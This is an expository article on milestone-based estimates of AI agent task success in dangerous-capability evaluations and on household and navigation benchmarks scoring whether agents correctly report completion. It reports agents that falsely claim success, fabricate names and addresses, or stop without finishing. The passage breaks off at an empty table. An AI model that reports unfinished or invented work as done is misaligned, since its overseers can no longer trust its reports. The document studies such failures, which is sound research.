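# How AI agents recognize that a milestone is complete, and what this does to estimates of full-task success

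## Who decides that a milestone has been reached

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. This program, which evaluators call the harness, gives the model a goal, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The harness also determines when a run ends. Developers and government institutes test agents on long tasks, and for dangerous tasks they want to know how likely an agent is to complete the whole task without help. Even a small probability can matter. A common way to estimate it is to split the task into stages, measure the agent's success rate at each stage and multiply the rates.

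In many of these tests, the evaluator detects when the agent has completed a stage and stops the test there. An agent working alone has to recognize for itself that a stage is complete, without deciding so too early, and then start the next one. If agents do this badly, multiplying the stage success rates will, other things equal, overstate how often an agent would complete the full task on its own.

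### Estimating a rare success in stages

The direct way to measure a success rate is to run the task many times and count the successes. This gets expensive when successes are rare. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the expected number of runs needed to get the first success is one divided by the success rate. Suppose an agent completes a task on average once in 400 attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 full runs, in each of which the agent attempts the whole task without help, has a 78% chance of seeing no successes.

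Suppose instead that the task has two stages and the agent passes each one 1 time in 20. A hundred tests of a stage will produce about five successes, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. Multiplying the two success rates, 1/20 × 1/20, gives the same 1 in 400 that the full runs would probably have missed. Testing each stage 100 times also gives a steadier estimate than 100 full runs. The variance falls by a factor of more than nine, partly because about 95 of the 100 full runs fail in the first stage and yield no information about the second.

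Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, turned this into a procedure in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method starts from a list of milestones, intermediate states through which (they assume) the task must pass on the way to its goal. If M1 stands for reaching the first milestone, M2 for reaching the second and so on, then

P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × P(M3 | M1, M2) × …

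where the vertical bar means "given that". The formula is exact as long as every successful run passes through all the milestones in the listed order, a condition that caused trouble when Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks.

To measure P(M2 | M1), the evaluator starts the agent in a prepared state, where the earlier milestones are already complete. Waiting for the agent to complete them itself would bring back the original problem. Phuong and colleagues took their prepared states from solutions that people had written. Højmark and colleagues mostly used the agent's own work, picking at random from runs that had reached that point. A stage trial is one test of one milestone from a prepared state, and the chained estimate is the product of the stage success rates.

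### The wallet task in stages and in one run

One task in the DeepMind paper is to set up a Bitcoin wallet, the software and secret keys used to hold and spend the currency. Its three milestones are downloading the wallet software, creating a wallet, and generating an address for receiving money. They almost have to happen in that order, since an agent can hardly create a wallet before it has the software. This makes the task useful for seeing what else the method leaves out.

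Stage trials split the wallet task into three. In the first trial, the agent starts on a fresh machine with the goal of setting up a wallet. The evaluator stops the trial and records a success once a working copy of the software is on the machine, or records a failure if the agent uses up its budget of steps first. The second trial starts with the software already on the machine and stops when a wallet exists. The third starts with a wallet in place and stops when the agent has generated an address. These are evaluator-ended trials, meaning that each one stops when the evaluator sees that the milestone has been reached or the budget is spent, regardless of whether the agent says it is done.

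*GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public implementation of the DeepMind tasks by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has one mode that runs the whole task and another that runs a single numbered milestone. In both, a person approves every step by default. This is mainly to keep the agent from sending spam or deleting files, but the person is also well placed to see when the agent reaches a milestone. The documentation lists the second and third wallet milestones among those that need no web browser, so an evaluator can leave the browser out. This helps the agent a little, because starting a stage without a browser is a strong hint that the downloading is over.

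*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) provides an older example of a full run. It tested four agents, three running on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, on setting up a Bitcoin wallet that was ready to send and receive payments. A run ended when the agent concluded that it had finished and returned an answer, or when it was clearly not going to finish, for instance because it kept repeating itself. None of the agents completed the task. One created a wallet but then got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to access its credentials. In a separate trial of "create a wallet", an evaluator could have stopped the agent when the wallet appeared and recorded a success. The trial of "generate an address" would then have begun from a wallet that the evaluator had set up, presumably with the credentials somewhere the agent could find them.

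Four points in the task separate what the evaluator knows from what the agent has to find out:

1. After the download, the evaluator knows that the file is complete, that it is the right program and that it runs on this machine. The agent has a progress message and a file with a plausible name. To learn more it has to try the program.
2. Before creating the wallet, an agent in a stage trial starts from a machine with one working installation. In a full run there may be three half-finished ones, and the agent has to know which of them worked.
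3. Once the wallet exists, the evaluator knows that it exists and that its password and recovery phrase are to hand. The agent has to establish this from the output of its own commands, keep the credentials, and not write a second wallet over the first.
4. Once there is an address, the evaluator knows that it belongs to this wallet and that nothing remains to be done. The agent has to check the first and realise the second.

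None of this is difficult for a competent person, but it is still work, and trials that the evaluator ends don't score the agent on it.

### What the agent has to do alone

In a full run, the agent has to recognize when it has reached the milestone and move on only then. If it treats a milestone as complete when it is not, that is a false completion. Kinniment and colleagues saw a clear case on another task, where an agent that was supposed to find new employees of a company made up names and email addresses. If the agent reaches the milestone but keeps working on it, undoes it or runs out of budget before starting the next stage, that is a missed completion. For example, an agent that keeps reinstalling working wallet software until it runs out of steps has missed a completion, even though the evaluator would have recorded a success at several points.

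An agent does not need to announce that it has reached an intermediate milestone. If it creates a wallet and its next command requests an address from that wallet, it has recognised the milestone in the only sense that matters for the rest of the run. Some evaluators already score runs this way. *DataClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial data analysis, uses a grader that reads the record of a run afterwards and looks for the expected intermediate values. If the agent has correctly reached a later milestone, the grader may infer that it also reached the earlier milestones that the later one depends on. The final milestone differs because the agent's declaration usually ends the run.

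False completions also differ in how much damage they do. If the download broke off halfway and the agent carries on regardless, the command to create a wallet fails. The agent reads the error message and, if it is good enough at debugging, goes back, having lost only a few steps. But if the agent copies an example address from the software's manual and reports it as its own, the address looks just like a real one, and there is no later step that could fail and reveal the mistake.

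This makes it hard to choose a stopping rule. In an agent-ended trial, the agent declares the milestone complete, the trial stops, and the evaluator then grades it. Højmark and colleagues ran their stage trials this way, ending each trial when the agent submitted an answer for the milestone. Such a trial catches false completions that an evaluator-ended trial misses, but it also counts a premature "done" as a failure when the agent would have corrected it a step later in a full run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a count in published safety results can support a claim only together with its sampling rule. For stage trials, that rule has to include what ended the trial, because two evaluators who both report 50 successes in 100 may otherwise have measured different abilities without readers being able to tell.

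An example with made-up numbers shows the difference between reaching a milestone and recognizing that it is complete. Out of 100 attempts at "create a wallet", the agent reaches the milestone in 50 when the evaluator decides when to stop. When the agent decides instead, it announces a wallet before one exists and stops trying in 5 of those 50, so it reaches the milestone in only 45. In 9 of those 45, it then overwrites the wallet or keeps working on it until the budget runs out. In the other 36, it moves on with the wallet intact.

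| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attainment rate, a | Probability of reaching the milestone in an evaluator-ended trial | 50 of 100, or 0.5 |
| Persistence rate, e | Among runs that would reach the milestone if kept going, the share in which the agent does not declare it complete first | 45 of 50, or 0.9 |
| Recognition rate, r | Among runs that reach the milestone, the share in which the agent treats it as complete and moves on with it intact | 36 of 45, or 0.8 |
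| Conversion rate, q | e times r, the factor that turns the attainment rate into the success rate of an agent working alone | 36 of 50, or 0.72 |

The agent's success rate on this stage is 50% when the evaluator ends the trial and 36% when the agent must decide for itself that it has finished. An agent that declares milestones complete too early will have a low persistence rate, e, while one that keeps working after reaching them will have a low recognition rate, r. Making an agent more cautious about declaring completion could therefore raise e and lower r.

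### Inability arguments and upper bounds

The size of this gap matters most when someone uses the estimate to claim that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes one kind of argument it can use, the inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) drafts an inability argument for cyberattacks and words the claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The developer lists the strategies that could lead to harm, picks proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do to carry them out, and shows that the model fails those tasks even under serious efforts to make it succeed. According to UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’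 arguments*, people make this argument implicitly whenever they use a capability test to show that a system is safe.

For such an argument, the evaluator needs an upper bound that the true success rate is very unlikely to exceed. A best guess is not enough, because after a run of failures it is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1%, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, takes 299 independent trials with no harmful result. By the same calculation, ruling out a success rate of 1 in 400 takes about 1,200 full runs, all failures.

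Stage trials reduce the effort this takes. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) revisit "Implement paper", a DeepMind task with four milestones. Two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone, so the chained estimate of full-task success is zero. That zero is unreliable, because an agent that succeeds at a stage one time in ten will still fail ten trials in a row about 35% of the time. Phuong and colleagues instead reported an upper bound of just under 1 in 2,700, at the 97.5% level.

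That figure is for a single complete attempt. Clymer and colleagues want the probability of catastrophe over the whole period of deployment to stay below a threshold, for example 0.1%, and a deployed model may get many attempts. Under the assumptions of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the same forty failures support the claim that the total chance of success is under 1% for at most 166 independent complete attempts. One of those assumptions, which they call the transport assumption, is that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as success rates from states the agent reaches by itself. Stage trials do not test this. It seems plausible when the evaluator provides a tidy machine and the password, but it is less obvious when the agent would find its own set-up easier to continue from than one prepared by someone else.

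Leaving recognition out of the calculation raises the chained estimate, which is the safer error when arguing that a model can't do a task. An evaluator who corrects for recognition by multiplying by too low a conversion rate may get a bound below the true success rate. A low conversion rate may also be easy to raise from outside the agent. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a model, partly because someone else could build better software around it. Even a short script that checks whether a wallet exists would handle some of the recognition for the agent.

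## The milestone method checked on ten agent tasks

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues compared chained estimates with full runs on ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, most of the estimates were too low, although they should be too high if stage trials leave out part of the work of a full run. The agents ran on GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, so the success rates are now out of date. The design still matters because the way the trials ended limits what the result can show about how agents recognize a completed milestone.

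### How the trials ran and who ended them

The tasks involve running Python code, using a terminal and solving logic and maths problems. In the scavenger hunt, for example, the agent solves a puzzle in a text file to learn which file to open next, and repeats this through a series of folders. In another task, it calculates how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. The simplest task is to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting each result. The experimenters chose tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, which should suit the milestone method.

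For each task, they made 100 full runs of up to 30 messages each. For the first milestone, they ran the agent 100 times up to its first submission and saved each transcript, along with the number of messages left. Each trial of a later milestone continued from a successful transcript of the previous one, so an agent that used many messages on the first milestone had fewer left for the second, as in a full run.

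The prompt specified which intermediate results the agent should submit and when. When the agent submitted one, a tool compared it with the known answer. These agent-ended trials stopped after the submission even if the answer was wrong, so the agent had one attempt at each milestone.

Højmark and colleagues do not state whether the agent saw the tool's verdict. If it did, an agent in a full run could have learned that its answer was wrong and corrected it. In a stage trial, the transcript from which the agent continued might have included a message that its previous answer was right, so the agent would not have had to judge that itself.

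### Two gradings of the same full runs

Højmark and colleagues graded every full run twice. Strict grading, which they call "idealized", required the agent to submit the correct value for every milestone, in the right order, and then the correct final answer. Outcome grading required only the correct final answer. Strict grading makes the method's assumption about milestones true by definition. Outcome grading is closer to what a safety evaluator wants to know, since an agent that skips milestones can still do the same harm.

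They also calculated an upper bound for each chained estimate, following the DeepMind procedure. For each stage, they started by treating all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the trial results. They then multiplied the stages' success rates together. The product has a 97.5% probability of being below the upper bound. All rates below are percentages.

| Task | Milestones | Full runs, strict grading | Chained estimate | Upper bound (97.5%) | Full runs, outcome grading |
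|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 79 |
| Food sales | 2 | 73 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 95 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 91 |
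| Double then double | 8 | 96 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 |

Under strict grading, the milestone method estimated full-task success well. The full-run success rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks, and the chained estimates averaged 44%, compared with 46% for the full runs. Under outcome grading, the full runs averaged 58%, and their success rate was above the interval's upper bound on seven tasks.

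Some of those seven misses may be due to chance, because the full-run rates are estimates from 100 runs, with a standard error of four or five percentage points in the middle of the range. One fewer success on the Collatz task would have put the rate inside the interval, as would two fewer on marathon pace. On the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks, the gaps are much too large to be chance.

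The upper bound was far too low on those three tasks. On the freon task, an evaluator would have reported that the agent almost certainly succeeds less than 65% of the time, but it got the right answer in 91 of 100 runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and their certificates hold only under that assumption.

### Why the close fit is not a test of recognition

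The close fit under strict grading is good evidence that multiplying the stage pass rates gives a sound estimate of full-task success. When a stage trial starts from the agent's own earlier successes, the agent passes the stage about as often as it does in a full run. But the agent's ability to recognize a completed milestone affected the estimate and the full-run results in the same way, so we can't tell from the fit whether agents are good at it.

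Højmark and colleagues used the same prompt for the stage trials and the full runs, including the instructions on what to submit and when. An agent that submits a script's output before fixing the last bug fails both the stage trial and the strictly graded full run. The stage trials therefore measured something close to a × q, whereas evaluator-ended trials would have measured a alone. The stage-trial and full-run results would still agree even if an agent lost half its successes to poor recognition.

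The instructions also made milestones easier to recognize than they are in most long tasks. An agent told to submit a particular Fibonacci number knows that the stage ends when it has that number. It may get the number wrong, but it doesn't have to work out that the milestone exists. An agent told only to set up a Bitcoin wallet has no list of intermediate results to submit.

To see the effect of recognition, the experimenters would have had to stop each stage trial as soon as the correct value appeared in the agent's output and leave the submission instructions out of the full runs. The difference between the two sets of rates would then have included the effect of recognition, along with other effects.

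### Successes that the milestones missed

Across the ten tasks, 582 of the 1,000 full runs ended with the correct final answer. In 121 of those, the agent had not submitted every milestone correctly and in order. The chained estimate therefore leaves out about a fifth of the successes.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the milestones covering only some of the ways to solve a task. For example, an agent can fill in a crossword or fix several bugs in a large program in almost any order. The same problem affects "Build product", one of the DeepMind tasks. Its milestones have the agent sign up for an online service before installing a piece of web software, but the agent could do these in either order.

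An agent can also get past a milestone without reaching it. One of the ten tasks had an intermediate question with 12 possible answers, so an agent guessing at random would be right one time in 12 and could carry on. In another case, the agent reached the answer by a calculation the experimenters hadn't expected, working in marathons per hour instead of kilometres.

The agent may have solved some milestones that looked unsolved, but forgotten to submit the result or used the wrong syntax. If it then uses the correct value in its next step, it has recognized the milestone even though the grading did not record it. An evaluator who counts such a run as a missed completion will underestimate the recognition rate. There is no published count of these cases. The 121 runs are an upper limit on such cases among the successful full runs, and they also include the guesses and the steps done out of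 order.

The opposite mistake also happened. Agents sometimes guessed the output of a long program correctly without running it, so a correct submission did not always mean the agent had done the work.

### The task that failed under strict grading

"Agent script" was the only task on which the estimate missed even under strict grading, and the cause was different. GPT-3.5-turbo had to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again depending on the output. Only seven of the 100 trials passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Trials of the second milestone started from those seven solutions and almost none succeeded, so the chained estimate was 0.1%.

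When the experimenters started the second stage from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%, more than four times the strictly graded full-run rate of 1%. The tidier starting point had turned an underestimate into an overestimate. The submission tool checked only the agent's answer, not the program behind it, which is presumably how poor work passed. An agent can pass the evaluator's test for a milestone and still be badly placed for the next stage.

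The upper bound of 0.3% was also too tight, because the calculation treats the second-stage trials as independent even though all of them began from the same seven transcripts. Still, the observed rate of 1%, which exceeded the bound, comes from a single success in 100 runs. An agent with a true success rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in 100 runs about 10% of the time, so the miss may be partly luck.

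### Evidence from newer agents

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this comparison with newer models. Four of the five experimenters turned to a different approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods that predict what agents can do from inputs such as computing power and a model's release date.

A repeat would be useful, because findings about single stages can go out of date quickly. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a security task in which they had to find a piece of information, carry out several other steps and then use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed before it had seen the information. It saw the information in 65.5% of runs when given an uninformative message, and in 95.4% when given a hint of the same length about how to tell the services on the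 network apart. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint lowered that share, and seeing the information no longer reliably predicted success.

Two other studies from 2026 compare single stages with whole projects, though neither calculates a chained estimate. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested agents on seven stages of analysing fly experiments, from raw video to statistics, with three trials per agent and task. Most agents reliably aligned the flies' paths and located points on their bodies when each was a separate task, but they passed these stages less often in the full pipeline. Earlier mistakes can't explain this, because the graders scored both stages independently of the agent's previous outputs.

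As in the 2024 experiment, the prompt for these full runs included the instructions for every stage. The difference may come from the length of the tasks. An agent has little chance to lose track in a run of at most 30 messages, while some of the fly stages would take a scientist days or months to build. Horstmann and colleagues blame the difficulty of managing long instructions and staying on task. They also found that agents struggled most when they had no set criterion and had to judge for themselves whether their current solution was good enough. The submission instructions made that judgment easier in 2024. A chained estimate for the whole pipeline would still have been zero, correctly, because no agent could track the flies' bodies even as a separate task.

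*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out a research project based on a published neuroscience paper. Three general-purpose agent programs scored higher overall when each stage began from material taken from the paper than when they built on their own earlier work. This is weaker evidence against multiplying the stages' success rates than it looks. The multiplied estimate already allows for failures in the early stages, and the scores are marks out of 100 on a single project, so they don't separate a poor start from later problems. The study's figures on self-assessment bear more directly on whether agents recognize that a milestone is complete. In the first round of full runs, agents reported success on as many as eight of the project's ten required claims, but no agent had met the criteria for more than four.

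In *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 3 of the 22 tasks for which its plan and its code modules had both been wrong when tested separately. It also failed 2 of the 7 tasks for which both had been right.

### Errors in opposite directions

A chained estimate built from evaluator-ended trials can therefore be too high or too low. Agents may fail to recognize milestones in a full run or lose track over a long task, which biases the estimate upward. They may also succeed by other routes, or the grader may miss milestones they have reached, and both of these bias it downward. The choice of starting states can bias it in either direction. Comparing the estimate with full runs shows only the net effect of these biases.

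The freon task illustrates how large a recognition problem the net result could hide. Its chained estimate was 56%, from trials that the agent ended, and its full-run rate under outcome grading was 91%. Suppose that recognition failures were costing the agent a fifth of its successes at each of the two stages. If the evaluator had ended the trials instead, the stage rates would not have included those losses, and the chained estimate would have been 0.556 / 0.8², or about 87%. An evaluator comparing that with the 91% full-run rate would have found a slight underestimate and might have concluded that recognition didn't matter, although it was causing 36% of the attempts that could otherwise have passed both milestones to fail.

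How much the errors cancel depends on the task. The freon task evidently has many routes to the right answer. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet has almost none besides the listed one, so omitting other routes lowers the estimate much less, and most of the error from leaving out recognition would remain.

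## Simulated household agents: finishing a task and reporting it finished

An evaluator can separate recognition errors from other errors by recording, for each run, whether the agent reached the goal and whether it then acted as if it had. Researchers have recorded both since 2017 for agents that navigate buildings. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to household tasks such as opening a fridge. Two models completed almost the same number of tasks, but one correctly reported finishing twice as many as the other.

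### Passing the goal and stopping at it

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent follows written directions through a scanned building that it has not seen before. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) required the agent to end each run itself with a stop action. A run succeeds if the agent stops less than 3 metres from the goal. They also reported oracle success, which counts every run in which the agent comes within 3 metres of the goal at any point, even if it keeps walking.

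When *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* was published in 2018, some researchers ended a run as soon as the agent got close enough to the goal, so the evaluator rather than the agent ended the trial. The paper recommended against this because an agent can reach the goal by chance without understanding that it has arrived.

Dividing the success rate by the oracle success rate gives a rough recognition rate, r, which is the share of runs reaching the goal in which the agent stopped there. People following the 2017 directions had a success rate of 86.4% and an oracle success rate of 90.2%, a ratio of 0.96. But an agent that picked a random direction, took five steps and stopped scored 13.2% and 18.3%, a ratio of 0.72. This agent had no way to recognize the goal, so a ratio of about 0.7 on this task is weak evidence that an agent can recognize it.

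*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles both measures for dozens of systems on a later version of the task, in which the agent moves in small steps instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. The table gives a selection of these results in percent, with the ratio added.

| System | Oracle success | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartWay with GPT-5.5 | 60.0 | 44.0 | 0.73 |
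| AgenticNav with GPT-5.5 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 0.85 |
| NaVILA | 62.5 | 54.0 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B, panoramic view | 78.5 | 72.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning | 80.7 | 75.7 | 0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ultra reasoning | 83.7 | 81.3 | 0.97 |

NaVILA and Qwen-RobotNav are models trained for navigation, and their figures cover the full test set. The other models' figures cover 100 episodes from it. The two GPT-5.5 rows suggest that the ratio depends on the harness as well as the model.

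GPT-6 Astra is a stronger example. Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, ran it on 50 of the same 100 episodes in a different harness, which checked the agent's stop decisions and allowed 100 steps instead of 500. The agent came within 3 metres of the goal in 31 episodes, but the harness accepted a stop there in only 18 of them, a ratio of 0.58. In eight others, the agent was within 3 metres when it ran out of steps. The published success rate of 52% counts those eight as successes. The rate falls to 36% if the agent is required to stop.

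### What the gap measures

In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) interpret a large gap between the two measures as a sign that an agent has difficulty learning when to stop. The gap received little attention for years. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Qi and Wu (2023) described their work as the first attempt to narrow it. They trained a separate model to review a finished path and pick out the place the directions described.

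The best evidence that the gap comes from recognition is an experiment in *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The agent had to find a named kind of object, such as a flower vase, in an unfamiliar house. It came within 0.25 metres of the right place in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. When the experimenters told the same agent, before each action, which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, it succeeded in 89%. Failures after reaching the goal fell from 24% of episodes to 5%.

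Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Each demonstration contains many examples of searching but only one of stopping, at the end. The agent therefore learns to search for kinds of objects that were never its goals in training, but not to recognize them.

The experiment also revealed errors that the gap between oracle success and success does not reflect. With the extra information, the agent reached the goal in 94% of episodes (the 89% and the 5% together) instead of 76%, and it no longer stopped in the wrong place. Presumably, some of the original runs had ended at the wrong object before the agent could find the right one. If that explains the whole increase, the agent's persistence rate, e, was 0.76/0.94, or about 0.81, and its recognition rate was 0.52/0.76, or about 0.68. The gap reflects only the recognition rate. The extra information may also have improved the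 search, in which case e was higher.

Agents can fail more often by stopping before they reach the goal than by reaching it and moving on. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), the agent stopped in 34.0% of episodes without having been within 3 metres of the goal at any decision point. In only 8.5% of episodes was it within 3 metres at a decision point before stopping elsewhere.

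The same holds for GPT-6 Astra at ultra reasoning. Only seven of its 300 runs failed after it entered the 3-metre circle. In another 49, it never entered the circle. It used the stop action in nearly every run, so at least 40 of those 49 ended because it chose to stop. In one, it saw a fireplace and pale seating like those in its directions and reported that it had arrived, 14.5 metres from the goal. It completed the same task in both other attempts, so it probably would have succeeded if it had kept going. The gap of 2.4 percentage points includes none of these early stops.

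Agents also sometimes stop without claiming to have arrived. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) compared agents' closing assessments with their true positions. One agent stopped 14.2 metres from the goal after 497 steps and judged that it had failed. Others were guessing when they stopped. An evaluator needs the agent to state its conclusion in order to distinguish giving up from a mistaken belief.

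Some apparent failures are grading errors. Liu and colleagues found that the grader marked an agent wrong for stopping at a couch that the building's labels called a sofa. When they audited one widely used set of episodes, they had to discard about a quarter because of missing or wrong labels.

### VIGIL: a separate score for the final report

VIGIL, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, requires the agent to report that it has finished. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, 125 for each of eight kinds of task. Four kinds are short and allow 5 to 20 steps. In these, the agent has to click on a visible object, walk up to one, find one that is out of view, or state whether an object is open or closed, or on or off. The other four combine these skills and allow 25 to 40 steps. In these, the agent has to operate an object it can see, find and operate one it can't, move objects in a set order,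 or deal with an obstacle first.

At each step, the agent has one camera image and the text of its last 20 turns. It can move, look up or down, act on a point in the image, or report. The simulator does not tell it whether an action worked. The agent ends an episode by reporting a status such as "success", "fail" or "closed", with a short explanation. Otherwise the episode runs until the agent uses up its steps or gives too many invalid commands.

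Each episode gets two scores:

- W is 1 if the goal condition is true in the simulated world when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 if W is 1 and the agent ended the episode with a report that matches the true state, and 0 otherwise.

When the task is a question about an object's state, the agent has nothing to change, so W records only whether the object is in view at the end, and the report has to name the object's actual state. On the other tasks, an agent that fails and reports "fail" still gets B = 0, but this doesn't count as a false report.

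Suppose the task is to turn on a lamp. An agent that turns it on but then wanders until its steps run out has a missed completion, with W = 1 and B = 0. In one published episode, the task was to open a fridge. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened it and reported success, while other models submitted reports that did not match the final state, some after trying and failing to open it. Reporting success with the fridge still shut is a false completion, with W = 0 and B = 0.

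In another episode, the agent had to say whether a microwave was open or closed. The microwave was closed and in view from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered correctly, but Doubao-Seed-1.8, a model from ByteDance, reported "open" and got W = 1 and B = 0. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away, walked towards a blue microwave on a counter and reported "closed". Its answer was correct, but it got W = 0 because it had moved away from the microwave it was supposed to check.

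### Finishing without reporting, and reporting without finishing

Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and analysed ten of them in detail. All figures below are percentages except B/W, which is a ratio calculated from their results. The second-to-last column covers episodes where the goal was met at the end and gives the share in which the agent made no report. The last column covers episodes where the goal was not met and gives the share in which the agent did make a report, including honest reports of failure.

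| Model | W | B | B/W | Goal true, no report | Goal not true, report made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 | 37.8 | 0.81 | 15.4 | 32.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 0.92 | 4.2 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 | 36.2 | 0.86 | 10.7 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 30.7 | 26.4 | 0.86 | 6.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 85.7 |
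| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5 | 21.3 | 0.72 | 19.0 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 0.84 | 6.0 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 0.48 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 0.44 | 50.4 | 14.1 |

The difference between finishing a task and reporting it finished is clearest when comparing Doubao-Seed-1.8 with InternVL3.5-38B, an open model. They reached the goal in 404 and 399 episodes respectively, so an evaluator who looked only at the state of the house would have rated them about equal. But Doubao also reported the result correctly in 371 of those episodes, and InternVL in 174.

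Most of InternVL's losses were missed completions. In 201 of its 399 goal-met episodes, it never reported anything and mostly kept moving around after reaching the goal. When agents reported correctly, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first reaching the goal, depending on the model. Agents thus either recognized completion almost at once or, in most cases, not at all. This pattern may partly reflect the step budgets, because the shortest tasks leave no time for a late report.

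The lack of feedback probably explains part of the problem. InternVL clicked on the right object in 99 of the 125 clicking episodes but got credit for a correct report in only 20. These clicks change nothing in the house, so the next image doesn't show whether the click worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got no feedback, yet it reported all 115 of its correct clicks. It may have assigned a higher probability to its clicks being correct, or it may have had a lower threshold for reporting.

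Claude Sonnet 4 made the opposite error, submitting false reports in 69.9% of all episodes, including 650 false claims of success. Excluding questions about an object's state, it correctly claimed success in about 154 episodes, so only about one in five of its success claims was true. About two in three were true for both Gemini and InternVL. InternVL seldom claimed success, but its claims were about as reliable as those of the best model in the comparison.

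GPT-5.4 made false reports in 540 episodes (54.0%), but only 302 of those reports were claims of success. It lost at most 35 episodes on the questions about an object's state, so most of the rest were probably reports such as "open" on tasks where the grader accepted only "success" or "fail". RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model trained for robotics, made the reverse mistake. It answered "success" or "fail" to every question about an object's state, so its B on those questions was 0% despite a W of 94.4%. Low scores like these partly reflect failure to follow the reporting format.

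Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the state of the house, or may report success to end the task regardless of what it has seen, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

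The version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons at length before acting failed to report in 6.8% of the episodes where it met the goal, compared with 42.3% for the version that doesn't. But it also submitted a report in more of its unfinished episodes (55.0%, up from 42.1%). It reached the goal less often, with W falling from 39.2% to 30.7%, yet B rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. If an evaluator had stopped the episodes when the goal was met, the version with the lower B might have looked better.

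Chen and colleagues also calculated what each model's B would have been if every episode had ended with a report of "success". InternVL's B would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, and that of the standard Qwen3-VL-32B from 18.9% to 28.9%. The other eight models would have scored lower, but this is weaker evidence of their good judgment than it seems, because "success" is never an accepted answer to the questions about an object's state. On the other seven kinds of task, a final "success" would by definition have turned every W into a B.

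### Telling the agent when it is blocked or too far away

An agent that keeps walking into a table may run out of steps before it can report that the task is finished. To test whether such obstacles explained the missing reports, Chen and colleagues repeated the episodes with two extra signals after each action. One indicated whether something had blocked the agent's path, and the other whether the agent had tried to operate an object from too far away. Neither indicated whether the task was complete. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

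| Model | W | B | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
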